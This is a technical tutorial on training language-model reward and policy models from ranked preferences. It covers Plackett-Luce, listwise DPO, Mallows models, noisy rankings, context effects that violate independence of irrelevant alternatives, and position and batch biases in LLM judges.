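A ranking within one set gives each output its own place, unlike a comparison of two groups, which doesn't separate their members. If an editor ranks four summaries in the order C, A, D, B, the developer knows that the editor judged A better than D, though not by how much. The Plackett-Luce model is the standard way to turn such rankings into scores, and it treats a ranking as repeated choices of the best remaining output.

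### The Plackett-Luce likelihood

At each stage, the chance that the judge picks an output is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of the exponentials for all outputs still available. If $r_{(i)}$ is the score of the output in place $i$, the probability of a complete ranking of $n$ outputs is

$$P(y_{(1)}\succ\dots\succ y_{(n)}\mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{e^{r_{(i)}}}{\sum_{j=i}^{n}e^{r_{(j)}}}$$

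With two outputs, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose outputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ have scores 2, 1 and 0, so their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. The judge picks $a$ first with probability $7.39/11.11 = 0.665$, and then prefers $b$ to $c$ with probability $2.72/3.72 = 0.731$. The ranking $a, b, c$ therefore has probability $0.665 \times 0.731 = 0.486$, while the reverse ranking has probability 0.024.

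The model assumes that an output's score does not depend on the other outputs in the set. Under this assumption, the judge is 2.72 times as likely to pick $a$ first as to pick $b$ first, whether or not $c$ is in the set. If the judge's opinion of an output changes with the other outputs shown, the model's likelihood is wrong, and so is every loss derived from it.

To find the gradient of the log-probability with respect to an output's score, add up the output's chances of being the judge's pick at each stage where it was available. Subtract this sum from 1, or from 0 for the output in last place. For the order $a, b, c$, the gradients are

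$$1-0.665 = 0.335,\qquad 1-0.245-0.731 = 0.024,\qquad -0.090-0.269 = -0.359$$

They sum to zero, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the probability unchanged. Rankings therefore determine only differences between scores.

A single ranking doesn't determine the size of those differences either. Doubling the scores to 4, 2 and 0 raises the probability of the observed order to 0.76, and larger scores raise it further. The model can learn the size of a gap only from how often judges disagree about similar outputs.

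### Using all or part of a ranking

A developer who has the editor's ranking can fit the full likelihood, split the ranking into pairs, or keep only part of it. The table shows the gradient on each summary's score when all four scores are equal, as they are at the start of training.

| What the loss uses | C (1st) | A (2nd) | D (3rd) | B (4th) | Information kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Plackett-Luce likelihood | +0.75 | +0.42 | −0.08 | −1.08 | 100% |
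| All six pairs, Bradley-Terry | +1.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −1.50 | 94% |
| Best against worst | +0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | 88% |
| Top choice only | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 39% |

The last column measures how precisely many such rankings would determine the outputs' relative scores if the Plackett-Luce model were correct and the outputs were close in quality. Using only one pair drawn at random from each ranking keeps 26% of that precision.

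Pairing the best output with the worst works well because the two are probably far apart, but the loss treats them as an ordinary pair, which exaggerates the gaps. In the three-output example, the log-odds are 3 that $a$ comes first and $c$ last rather than the reverse, so the model learns a gap of 3 between them instead of 2. This matters little if the developer needs only the order of the outputs, but it distorts rewards whose size affects training.

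The choice of pair also affects comparisons between methods. When Leng and colleagues trained models with DPO on the best and worst responses instead of a random pair, their group losses still outperformed DPO, but by a smaller margin.

### Why pairs from one ranking are not independent evidence

Three outputs form three pairs, which have eight possible combinations of results. Six are rankings, and the other two are cycles, such as $a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$, and $c$ over $a$. If the editor ranks $a$ above $b$ and $b$ above $c$, then $a$ must be above $c$, but a loss that treats the pairs as independent counts this third result as new evidence. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, such a loss gives the two cycles a combined probability of 0.13, although no ranking can produce them.

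The fitted scores are still correct on average if the Plackett-Luce model holds. In the example, the three orders that put $a$ above $b$ have a combined probability of 0.731, exactly the Bradley-Terry value for a gap of 1. But the loss overstates the amount of evidence. For $n$ outputs of similar quality, the true variance of the fitted scores is $(n+1)/3$ times what it would be if the pairs were independent. The six pairs from four outputs therefore provide as much information as 3.6 independent comparisons, and the 45 pairs from ten outputs provide as much as about 12.

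If the developer adds up the pairs, a prompt with ten outputs gets 45 times the weight of a prompt with two. Averaging over the pairs gives both prompts the same weight, which is too little for the longer ranking. Dividing the sum by $(n+1)/3$, where $n$ is the number of outputs, gives each ranking roughly the right weight. A single mistake can also affect several pairs. If the editor accidentally puts the best of four summaries last, three of the six pairs are wrong.

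Statisticians call a product of such dependent terms a composite likelihood. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, argue on this basis that splitting rankings into pairs wastes information. They trained each of three models separately with pairwise DPO and with its Plackett-Luce version, for the same number of steps. They then ranked fixed responses by each trained model's probabilities and measured the Spearman correlation with the target order (1 means identical orders). The correlation was higher with the Plackett-Luce version for all three models, but only by 0.005 to 0.014.

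### Listwise DPO

DPO scores an output by $\beta L(y)$, where $L(y)$ is again its log-ratio between the policy and the reference model. The full formula for the reward also has a normalising term:

$$r(x,y) = \beta L(y) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible outputs, so nobody can compute it for a language model. But it depends only on the prompt. At each stage of the Plackett-Luce product, it multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same factor, $Z(x)^\beta$, and cancels. Writing $g_{(i)}$ for the first term of the formula, for the output in place $i$, gives the listwise DPO loss:

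$$\mathcal L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\Big(g_{(i)} - \log\sum_{j=i}^{n}e^{g_{(j)}}\Big)$$

With two outputs, this is ordinary DPO. With $\beta = 0.1$, outputs whose log-probabilities have risen by 20, 10 and 0 relative to the reference model have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and training pushes them by the amounts calculated above, times $\beta$. The $Z(x)$ terms cancel only if all the outputs answer the same prompt. If the ranking includes answers to different prompts, these terms differ and remain in the loss.

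Blume, Uzkent and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment*, tested the loss on rankings with a known order. They had a language model start with an accurate caption of a video and add errors one at a time, so each caption contained all the errors of the one before. They then trained two video models on these chains, using ordinary DPO on the top two captions, a loss that compares the best caption with all the others, or the full ranking. On one test set, an automated judge scored one model's captions 7.33, 7.35 and 7.46 out of 10 for relevance under the three methods, respectively. The full ranking also scored highest or tied for highest on the other qualities measured, but the gains were small even though the rankings were nearly noise-free.

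### Models that use only the order

In the Plackett-Luce model, a large gap makes a reversal very unlikely. Mallows-type models instead start from a central ranking and make other rankings less likely the further they are from it. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, use a version with a simple formula for the judge's first choice:

$$P(\text{pick } y \text{ from } S) = \frac{\phi^{d}}{1+\phi+\dots+\phi^{|S|-1}}$$

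Here $d$ is the number of outputs in $S$ that the central ranking places above $y$, and $\phi$, between 0 and 1, measures how much judges disagree. With three outputs and $\phi = 0.5$, the probabilities are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, regardless of how much the outputs differ in quality.

To train on this model, Tang and Feng replace its yes-or-no comparisons with smooth logistic curves. The resulting loss has its largest gradient when two scores are close. If a ranking contradicts the model's scores by 4 points, the Bradley-Terry gradient has a size of 0.98, while the slope of the smoothed comparison is only 0.018. This limits the harm from a mistaken label, but it also limits how much a correct label can fix a badly wrong score.

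They sampled five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in several ways. The table shows win rates on two benchmarks against reference answers from versions of GPT-4.

| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% |
| DPO, all pairs implied by the top two | 38.5% | 33.0% | 29.6% |
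| Plackett-Luce, top choice | 48.1% | 41.3% | 35.6% |
| Plackett-Luce, top two in order | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% |
| Mallows, one pair | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% |
| Mallows, top choice | 51.2% | 39.2% | 36.3% |
| Mallows, top two in order | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% |

Much of the improvement on AlpacaEval disappears after adjustment for length, so the new methods may partly have taught the model to write longer answers. Splitting the ranking into pairs did worse than using one pair. Leng and colleagues, by contrast, found that an all-pairs loss did better than DPO on random pairs, but their loss averaged over pairs, compared only responses from the top group with responses from the bottom group, and included a likelihood term for the good responses.

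Haldar and colleagues replace the ranking likelihood with a divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. One distribution samples high-ranked responses more often, and the other low-ranked ones. In the version based on total variation, each response contributes to the loss a logistic function of its own score, multiplied by a weight fixed by its rank, which is in effect a fixed reward for that rank. For four responses, their formula gives weights of 0.50, 0.25, −0.11 and −0.64, roughly in proportion to the Plackett-Luce gradients at equal scores.

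They trained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on rankings of five responses. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's answers beat those of the untrained model 55.3% of the time with the total-variation loss, 50.8% with the Mallows method and 48.6% with Plackett-Luce. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 94.8%, 83.2% and 68.9%. The training data included only rankings in which neighbouring responses had clearly different scores, so the results don't show how well the method works on near-ties.

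### Pairs chosen from a larger pool

Many developers sample $N$ responses, keep the best, and pair it with a random or the worst response from the same pool. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a Bradley-Terry reward model learns from such pairs. The simplest case assumes a judge who never errs and a rejected response drawn independently of the pool. The learned reward is then the log of how much more often a response appears as the best of $N$ than as a single draw. If $F(y)$ is the share of responses that are no better than $y$, and no single response is common, the gap between two responses is

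$$r(y)-r(y') = (N-1)\log\frac{F(y)}{F(y')}$$

If one response is better than 90% of the pool and another is better than 45%, the gap between their learned rewards is 0.69 for $N = 2$ and 10.4 for $N = 16$. The reward model learns the right order, but its gaps depend on $N$ and on where the responses fall in the pool, not on how much better one response is than the other. With pairs from the same pool there is no exact formula, but as $N$ grows the learned gaps approach those of the corresponding independent case.

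A large $N$ makes the order easier to learn because the gaps between the compared responses are wider, but almost every comparison then involves a response near the top, so the data contain little information about the order of mediocre ones. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large $N$ when preference labels are scarce, and a small $N$ with more pairs when labels are cheap. In a test with a reward model in place of the human judge, 2,048 pairs with $N = 16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N = 2$, but the $N = 2$ setup needed half as many generated responses. On synthetic data with 131,072 pairs, $N = 2$ was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than $N = 8$.

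The advice for scarce labels assumes that picking the best of $N$ takes about as much work as comparing two. This may be true of images that people can take in at a glance. Pukdee and colleagues also suggest a knockout tournament and say it takes $\log_2 N$ comparisons, but that is the number of rounds. Finding the best of 16 takes 15 comparisons, so the 2,048 pairs would require 30,720 comparisons instead of 8,192. For long texts that people compare two at a time, $N = 2$ takes less work.

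The developer can also change which responses enter the pool. The gap between two responses grows with the share of the pool that lies between them in quality. On a safety dataset, adding low-scoring responses to the pool improved accuracy, and adding high-scoring ones reduced it substantially.

### Noisy rankings

Errors near the top of a ranking do the most harm to Plackett-Luce training. In *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained models on rankings of four responses, which they corrupted in two ways. They either swapped the two neighbouring responses with the closest scores or moved a lower-ranked response to the top. They then measured Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, on clean rankings. The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter model.

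| Training rankings | DPO on pairs | Plackett-Luce | Robust Plackett-Luce, $\rho = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Closest neighbours swapped in all rankings | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| Wrong response at the top of 40% of rankings | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 |
| Wrong response at the top of all rankings | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

The robust loss assumes that the recorded ranking may be wrong with probability $\rho$, and that in this case the true ranking is the one that the current model finds least likely:

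$$\mathcal L_{\text{rob}} = (1-\rho)\,\mathcal L(\text{observed order}) + \rho\,\mathcal L(\text{worst order})$$

Wu and colleagues prove that the worst order always runs from the lowest score to the highest, so the program can find it by sorting the scores instead of checking every possible order. In the three-output example, the observed order $a, b, c$ has a loss of 0.72 and the worst order has a loss of 3.72, which gives a combined loss of 1.02 for $\rho = 0.1$. The worst-order term stops the gaps between scores from growing without limit. For two outputs with $\rho = 0.1$, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2, where the model predicts the recorded winner with probability 0.9.

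The correction needs tuning. With $\rho = 0.10$, the 8-billion-parameter model did worse than with ordinary Plackett-Luce in every row of the table. Wu and colleagues also tested the correction in training where the policy generates the responses and a reward model ranks them. Without the correction, the model's answers beat the dataset's preferred answers 25.0% of the time with pairs and 23.8% with lists of four. With $\rho = 0.05$, the figures rose to 27.7% and 28.9%, so most of the gain came from the correction rather than the longer lists.

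### List length, partial rankings and ties

Lists of about four to eight outputs seem to give most of the benefit. Leng and colleagues found that accuracy rose as groups grew from two to eight responses and levelled off at 16. Averaging over all the pairs in a group gives the same expected update as using one random pair, but with less noise. In Tang and Feng's experiments with the Mallows loss and top choices, the AlpacaEval win rate was 48.7% with two responses, 50.5% with three and 51.2% with five, while training time rose from 2.3 to 3.5 hours.

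Collecting the order of the lower places takes more work and may not improve results. With five responses, Tang and Feng got 53.0% from the top two places, 52.6% from the top three and 51.1% from the full order. They suggest that the lower places are harder to judge and add noise, but the standard error was about 1.7 points, so the decline could be due to chance.

The Plackett-Luce model handles partial rankings by stopping early. If the editor names C as the best summary and A as the second best, the probability is

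$$\frac{e^{r_C}}{e^{r_C}+e^{r_A}+e^{r_D}+e^{r_B}}\cdot\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_D}+e^{r_B}}$$

D and B appear in the denominators because the editor saw them and preferred the others. A summary the editor never saw should not appear at all, since its absence from the top two is no evidence of its quality.

In *MoPLEx*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend each ranking with unseen responses from an untrained model. They place these below the ranked responses, in no particular order, because they expect them to be worse. A ranking model scored over 81% of the added responses below the existing ones. They want longer rankings in order to separate groups of judges with different tastes, which short rankings can make impossible. Suppose half the judges rank four outputs as $a,b,c,d$ and half as $b,a,d,c$. If each judge ranks only three of the four, the results look the same as if half preferred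 $a,b,d,c$ and half $b,a,c,d$. In general, rankings of up to $2k-1$ outputs can't always distinguish $k$ groups.

A tie can mean that the judge couldn't decide or that the outputs are equally good. If the judge couldn't decide, the developer can add the probabilities of all orders consistent with the tie. For a tie between $a$ and $b$ above $c$, the sum is $0.486 + 0.216 = 0.70$ with the scores above. If the outputs are equally good, the developer can average the losses of the two orders, which pulls the scores of $a$ and $b$ together. Breaking ties by the order in which the outputs appeared on the screen would train the model on an arbitrary preference.

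Some outputs can't be ranked against each other. Blume and colleagues give the example of two captions for a picture of an empty table, one mentioning a bowl of fruit and the other a pitcher of water. Both are wrong, and forcing the judge to order them adds noise. An interface that allows ties avoids this.

### Turning ranks into rewards for reinforcement learning

A reward model trained on comparisons may order outputs well but measure the gaps between them badly, and GRPO uses those gaps. Suppose four outputs have rewards of 5.0, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of 1.73, −0.52, −0.58 and −0.64. Training then makes the second-best output less likely because the first output's high score raises the mean. If the reward model got that score wrong, the error affects the advantages of all four outputs.

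Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, replace the rewards with evenly spaced advantages. The output with rank $k$ in a group of $G$ gets

$$A = 2 - (k-1)\cdot\frac{4}{G-1}$$

The four outputs get 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2. An output's advantage, averaged over many groups, is $4w - 2$, where $w$ is its chance of beating another output from the current policy. An output that wins 75% of the time has an average advantage of 1. The same output's average advantage falls during training, even if the judge's standards stay the same, because the competing outputs improve.

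Choi and colleagues used the rank-based method to train models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on summarisation and chat, with eight outputs per group. GPT-5 then compared the results with GRPO's at the same training step. With the largest model, the rank-based method won 52% to 61% of comparisons on summaries and 46% to 59% on chat. It typically reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. Some of this speed may come from larger updates, because the mean squared advantage at this group size is 1.7 times GRPO's. Dividing the rank advantages by their standard deviation would remove this difference and make the comparison fairer.

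Ranks can't correct a wrong order, and *GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, points out that a reward model that reverses two outputs misdirects GRPO's updates. Ranks can make this worse when the outputs are nearly equal, because the best and worst still get advantages of 2 and −2 even if only noise separates them. Tied outputs should each get the average of the advantages for the places they share, so if every output ties, they all get zero. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) trains a reward model that ranks the whole group directly and reports gains over standard group-based training on reasoning tasks and open-ended writing.

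## Rankings that depend on which other outputs are shown

The Plackett-Luce model's assumption that an output's score doesn't depend on the rest of the set rests on Luce's choice axiom, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce stated in 1959. If $T$ is a subset of $S$, then for any output $y$ in $T$,

$$P(y\mid S) = P(T\mid S)\,P(y\mid T)$$

Here $P(T\mid S)$ is the chance that the judge's pick from $S$ falls in $T$. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the pick falls in $\{a,b\}$ with probability 0.91. Multiplying this by 0.731, the chance that $a$ beats $b$, gives the 0.665 chance that $a$ comes first.

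The axiom implies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the odds between two outputs are the same in every set that contains both:

$$\frac{P(a\mid S)}{P(b\mid S)} = \frac{P(a\mid S')}{P(b\mid S')}$$

If every output has some chance of winning, Plackett-Luce probabilities are the only ones with this property.

### Near-duplicates

Suppose $a$ and $b$ are equally good, so each wins half the time. If someone adds $a'$, a copy of $a$, all three have the same score, and Plackett-Luce lowers $b$'s chance of winning from 1/2 to 1/3. Real judges who like $b$ would still pick it, and the others would split between $a$ and $a'$, so $b$ would keep its 1/2 and the two copies would get 1/4 each. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of guessing a person's favourite pet, where adding "feline" to "dog" and "cat" shouldn't make people less likely to choose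 "dog".

When a developer fits scores to such choices, the error can reverse the ranking. Suppose 60% of people want one type of answer and 40% want another, and every list has two answers of the majority's type and one of the minority's. The majority's answers each win 30% of the time, and the minority's answer wins 40%. Plackett-Luce therefore scores the minority's answer higher, by $\log(0.4/0.3) = 0.29$. If each list had one answer of each type, it would correctly score the majority's answer higher, by 0.41.

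Xu and colleagues work out when this happens if the policy writes the lists. Under the model, types with equal scores win in proportion to their shares of the list. If the policy writes the majority's type 80% of the time, that type makes up on average 50% of pairs that contain both types, 60% of such lists of three and 66% of such lists of four. The learned reward favours the minority's type when the percentage of people in the majority is below this average share, so with a 60% majority, it does so for lists of four but not for pairs. For lists longer than two, the threshold rises as the policy gets better at writing what most people want.

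They saw the same reversal in a reward model trained on answers to one factual question. The judge, GPT-4, picked a GPT-4 answer over a GPT-3.5 answer about 70% of the time, whether the list had one answer from each model or three from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5. The reward model chose the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs after training on pairs, but in fewer than half after training on lists of four.

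Comparing two outputs at a time avoids this failure, but the ranking can still depend on which other outputs are included. Suppose 60% of judges rank three outputs $b, a, c$ and 40% rank them $a, c, b$. Output $b$ beats $a$ 60% of the time, but $a$ always beats $c$, so $a$ wins 70% of its comparisons overall and $b$ wins 60%. A Bradley-Terry model trained on equal numbers of all three pairs therefore scores $a$ above $b$, though it would score $b$ above $a$ if $c were left out of the data. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a simulation in which adding a third option changed the trained policy from almost never choosing one answer to almost always choosing it.

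*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes the stricter requirement that adding copies of an existing answer should leave the whole learned reward function unchanged. Merging near-identical outputs before showing the list to the judge is an easy step toward this.

### Models in which company matters

A more flexible model lets the other outputs in the set raise or lower an output's score. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, show that any pattern of choices can be written as a sum of an output's own score, effects of single companions, effects of pairs of companions, and so on. Their context-dependent utility model keeps only the first two:

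$$u(y\mid S) = r_y + \sum_{z\in S,\; z\neq y} w_{yz}, \qquad P(y\mid S) = \frac{e^{u(y\mid S)}}{\sum_{y'\in S} e^{u(y'\mid S)}}$$

Here $w_{yz}$ is the effect of $z$ on the score of $y$. For the duplicates, let every $r$ be 0, let $a$ and $a'$ lower each other's scores by $\log 2 = 0.69$, and let every other effect be 0. The exponentiated scores of $a$, $a'$ and $b$ are then 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which gives the right probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. With a third copy, each copy's score falls by 1.39 and the probability of $b$ is 57% instead of 50%, because adding the pairwise effects overstates the combined effect of several copies.

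The extra flexibility needs many more parameters. Seshadri and colleagues also describe a low-rank version, in which each output has two short vectors, the first for how it affects others and the second for how others affect it. The effect $w_{yz}$ is the inner product of one output's first vector and the other's second.

| Model | Free parameters for $n$ outputs | $n = 10$ | $n = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
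| Plackett-Luce | $n-1$ | 9 | 99 |
| Pairwise effects, vectors of length 2 | $4(n-1)$ | 36 | 396 |
| All pairwise effects | $n(n-1)-1$ | 89 | 9,899 |
| Any dependence on the set | $(n-2)2^{n-1}+1$ | 4,097 | about $6\times10^{31}$ |

Seshadri and colleagues prove that lists of a single size can never determine the pairwise effects, however many verdicts are collected. If judges always see $a$, $b$ and $c$ together and pick them 80%, 10% and 10% of the time, the model can match those figures with any probabilities for the three pairs. Data on all sets of two different sizes are enough, unless the two sizes are pairs and the full set. A developer who always shows four outputs needs to add some lists of three.

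Sampled outputs are usually new, so a model has to use their content to predict how they affect each other's rankings. *DeepHalo* (2026) is a neural choice model that lets the developer limit how many other items can jointly affect an item's score. In *Learning Groupwise Multivariate Scoring Functions Using Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Ai, Wang and colleagues train a network that takes a fixed number of documents together and scores each one. For longer lists, they shuffle the documents, split the list into overlapping groups, and average each document's scores over the groups that contain it.

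That network's output depends on the order of its inputs. *SetRank* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) avoids this with self-attention, which updates each document's representation with a weighted sum over all the documents. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so each document keeps the same score when the inputs are shuffled, and the ranking doesn't change.

Pang and colleagues compared SetRank with LambdaMART, a tree-based method that scores each document alone. The table gives NDCG, a measure of ranking quality from 0 to 1, for the top ten results.

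| Search data | LambdaMART | SetRank | SetRank with LambdaMART's order as input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Istella | 0.659 | 0.674 | 0.683 |
| Microsoft | 0.464 | 0.443 | 0.470 |
| Yahoo | 0.738 | 0.740 | 0.745 |

Without LambdaMART's help, SetRank did better than LambdaMART on one dataset, worse on another and about the same on the third. Ai and colleagues had a similar result on the Microsoft data. Their network's NDCG for the top five rose from 0.431 to 0.445 when it processed 64 documents together instead of one at a time, but LambdaMART, which scores each document separately, reached 0.446.

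A setwise model can also rank less accurately when lists are longer than those it was trained on. When Pang and colleagues trained SetRank on lists of 40 documents and tested it on lists of 500, NDCG for the top ten fell from 0.677 to 0.655. A variant that first summarises the list in 20 vectors fell less, from 0.674 to 0.666.

### Turning a context-dependent score into a reward

A developer can average an output's score over many sets, or use its score in the set at hand. The average needs a reference distribution $q$ that specifies which companions $C$ the output appears with:

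$$\bar r(y) = \mathbb{E}_{C\sim q}\big[u(y\mid C\cup\{y\})\big]$$

A choice model determines scores only up to a constant within each set, so the developer should compare outputs' average scores only when those outputs were shown with the same other outputs. Averaging each output's probability of winning instead of its score also avoids the problem, if the sets are the same size.

Suppose outputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ score 1, 0.8 and 0, but $c$ is a clearly worse version of $b$ and its presence adds 0.6 to $b$'s score. Marketing researchers call this the attraction effect, which *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) defines as an increase in preference for an option when a decoy that it dominates joins the set. Adding $c$ changes the result from $a$ leading $b$ by 0.2 to $b$ leading $a$ by 0.4. If $c$ appears in a share $s$ of the reference sets, $a$'s average lead over $b$ is $0.2 - 0.6s$,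 so $a$ ranks first only if $s$ is below one third. The table shows the GRPO advantages without division by the standard deviation.

| Reward | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, with $c$ in 20% of reference sets | +0.36 | +0.28 | −0.64 |
| Average, with $c$ in 50% of reference sets | +0.30 | +0.40 | −0.70 |
| Score in the group $\{a,b,c\}$ | +0.20 | +0.60 | −0.80 |
| Score in the group $\{a,b\}$ | +0.10 | −0.10 | not present |

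With averaging, whether $a$ or $b$ ranks higher here depends on the reference distribution the trainer chooses. If users will see two answers side by side, the reference sets should be pairs they are likely to see. Once the distribution is fixed, each output has a fixed reward that the developer can store and compare across groups. But like any fixed rewards, these can't make an even spread of outputs score higher than every other distribution.

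Averaging also takes many calls to the scoring model. When $c$ is in half of the sets, $b$'s score has a standard deviation of 0.3. Its average over nine random sets therefore has a standard error of 0.1, which is as large as its lead over $a$. Using the same companions for every output reduces noise that affects all the outputs, but it doesn't help here because this noise affects only $b$.

Some developers save judge calls by comparing every output with one fixed answer, or anchor. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) reports that the choice of anchor often matters at least as much as the choice of judge. Correlation with human judgments was 0.18 to 0.31 higher with the best anchor than with the worst, depending on the judge. An anchor that beats or loses to almost everything can't separate the other answers, so a middling one is more useful.

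If the score stays conditional on the set, the rewards have meaning only within one group. The same text can get a positive advantage in one group and a negative one in the next, so the developer has to recompute rewards throughout training. In the example, training makes $c$ rarer, so $b$ loses its bonus and $a$ overtakes it. This dependence on the other outputs is useful when it penalizes duplicates, as with the count of distinct ideas. But when it arises because decoys sway the judge, training rewards the policy for the judge's error.

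### Measured effects of company

Seshadri and colleagues tested IIA on survey data covering 5,029 trips to work and 3,157 shopping trips in the San Francisco Bay Area. They rejected it with a p-value of $10^{-7}$, and models with pairwise effects predicted held-out choices better. The p-value doesn't measure the size of the effect, and some of the effect may come from differences between people, because travellers with different options may also have different tastes.

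*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that contextual cues also substantially changed the choices of all 12 language models tested, and that neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced the effect.

An answer's position affects some judges much more than others. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had judges from four older open-weight families compare pairs of answers in both orders, and 55.4% of the verdicts reversed when the answers swapped places. Independent random errors can't produce more than 50%, so the judges must have favoured a position. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026), judges ranked texts by how humorous they were. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters ranked the first text shown in last place in 39% of 75 rankings, and a Qwen model with 72 billion did so in 67%. For lists of five, chance would give 20%. By contrast,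 in 15,000 rankings of five responses in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), a response's chance of coming first ranged only from 17.9% to 22.4%, depending on its position.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, separate the effect of an item's position from the effect of the other items in the list. They asked five open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters to judge 2,000 items per task in batches of 25, then assigned the items to new random batches. The new batches changed 11% to 22% of the decisions on harmful comments and short exam answers, 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than changes such as rewording the instruction did. For models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, 6% to 15% of decisions changed. On star ratings, an easier task, the smaller models changed 2.9% to 3.9% of their decisions. Agreement with human labels barely changed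 on average, so an accuracy check would not have revealed the problem.

Longer lists can also change a model's decisions with little change in its average accuracy. Xie and Alanwar cite a text annotation study in which batches of 25 to 100 items lowered most models' accuracy by less than 2 points. They also cite a study in which GPT-4 labelled violent speech less often in larger batches.

Removing an option can also reorder the rest. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) found the largest changes when the removed option was the correct answer. But when a test compares lists from different questions, differences in question difficulty can look like effects of list composition. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026), a judge ranked lists of two correct and six wrong answers to 12,184 questions. It ranked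 more reliably when correct answers were more common in the question's full pool, even though every list had the same mix.

### Shuffling and repeated subsets

Shuffling each list before a single judgment stops position from consistently favouring the same outputs, but each judgment is still noisy. Averaging judgments over several orders also reduces the noise. *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combined judgments from seven orders of each list, which raised the share of lists in which the judge picked the best answer from 86.0% to 91.3% with GPT-5.4, and from 86.3% to 89.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

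*Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) measured how well rankings of 25 films or books agreed when the same list appeared in different orders.

| Method | Kendall's $\tau$ between orders | Model passes per list |
|---|---|---|
| One order | 0.58–0.70 | 1 |
| Average of three shuffles | 0.72–0.80 | 3 |
| Pick the best, remove it, reshuffle, repeat | 0.76–0.83 | 25 |

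A fourth method, which estimates position bias and corrects for it, most often put a relevant item in the top five. But its rankings had a $\tau$ below 0.13, so good results at the top don't guarantee a stable order. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) instead corrects for position during fine-tuning by weighting training examples by estimated bias. This avoids repeated calls later.

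Shuffling a list does not remove the effect of which items share it. Xie and Alanwar attribute 11% to 22% of the variation between batches to this effect alone. If the share is 15%, averaging scores over nine orders leaves $0.15 + 0.85/9 = 24\%$ of the variance. But when context effects are small, the number of changed decisions grows with the square root of the variance, so about 49% of the changes remain. In their tests, majority votes over nine orders left 52% to 60% of the changes.

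Judging each item in several random subsets also averages over which other items are shown, but it doesn't reproduce the verdicts from judging items alone. Verdicts from one random batch differed from single-item verdicts on 10.9% to 19.8% of decisions, and majority verdicts from fifteen batches still differed on 8.4% to 17.8%. Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items alone and storing the model's processing of the shared instructions to avoid most of the extra computation.

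### The case for a single score

When a judge scores each output separately, an output's reward doesn't depend on which other outputs are shown. Separate scoring also takes few judge calls. *Think Before You Score* (2026) points out that a group of $G$ outputs needs $G$ separate scores but $G(G-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons. For eight outputs, that is 8 calls against 28, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

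Irrelevant features can influence a judge less when it scores outputs separately than when it compares them. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, rewrote the losing response in a pair to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering. The judge's preference flipped in about 35% of cases when it compared the two responses directly, and in 9% when it scored them separately. But separate scores may make small real differences harder to detect.

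Repeated calls to a judge can give more consistent rewards when it ranks responses together than when it scores them separately. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), rewards from ranking a group together had a variance of 0.016 across repeated calls, compared with 0.026 for separate scores. But each repeat used the same responses, so the test didn't measure how much a response's reward varies when the others in its group change.

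A sensible default is therefore to train a reward model that scores each output alone, using pairs or lists without near-duplicates, grouped and ordered at random. The reward model then averages out much of the context noise across many verdicts, without extra calls during policy training. A setwise model needs lists of several sizes and labels that reflect the effect of the other outputs shown. *From Absolute to Relative* trains its ranking model on whole lists, but takes most of the order among equally correct answers from a model that scores each one alone, so those labels contain little information about that effect. A setwise model's extra parameters are most worthwhile when the judge's reaction to the other outputs is part of the goal, as with a reader who wants three different suggestions.

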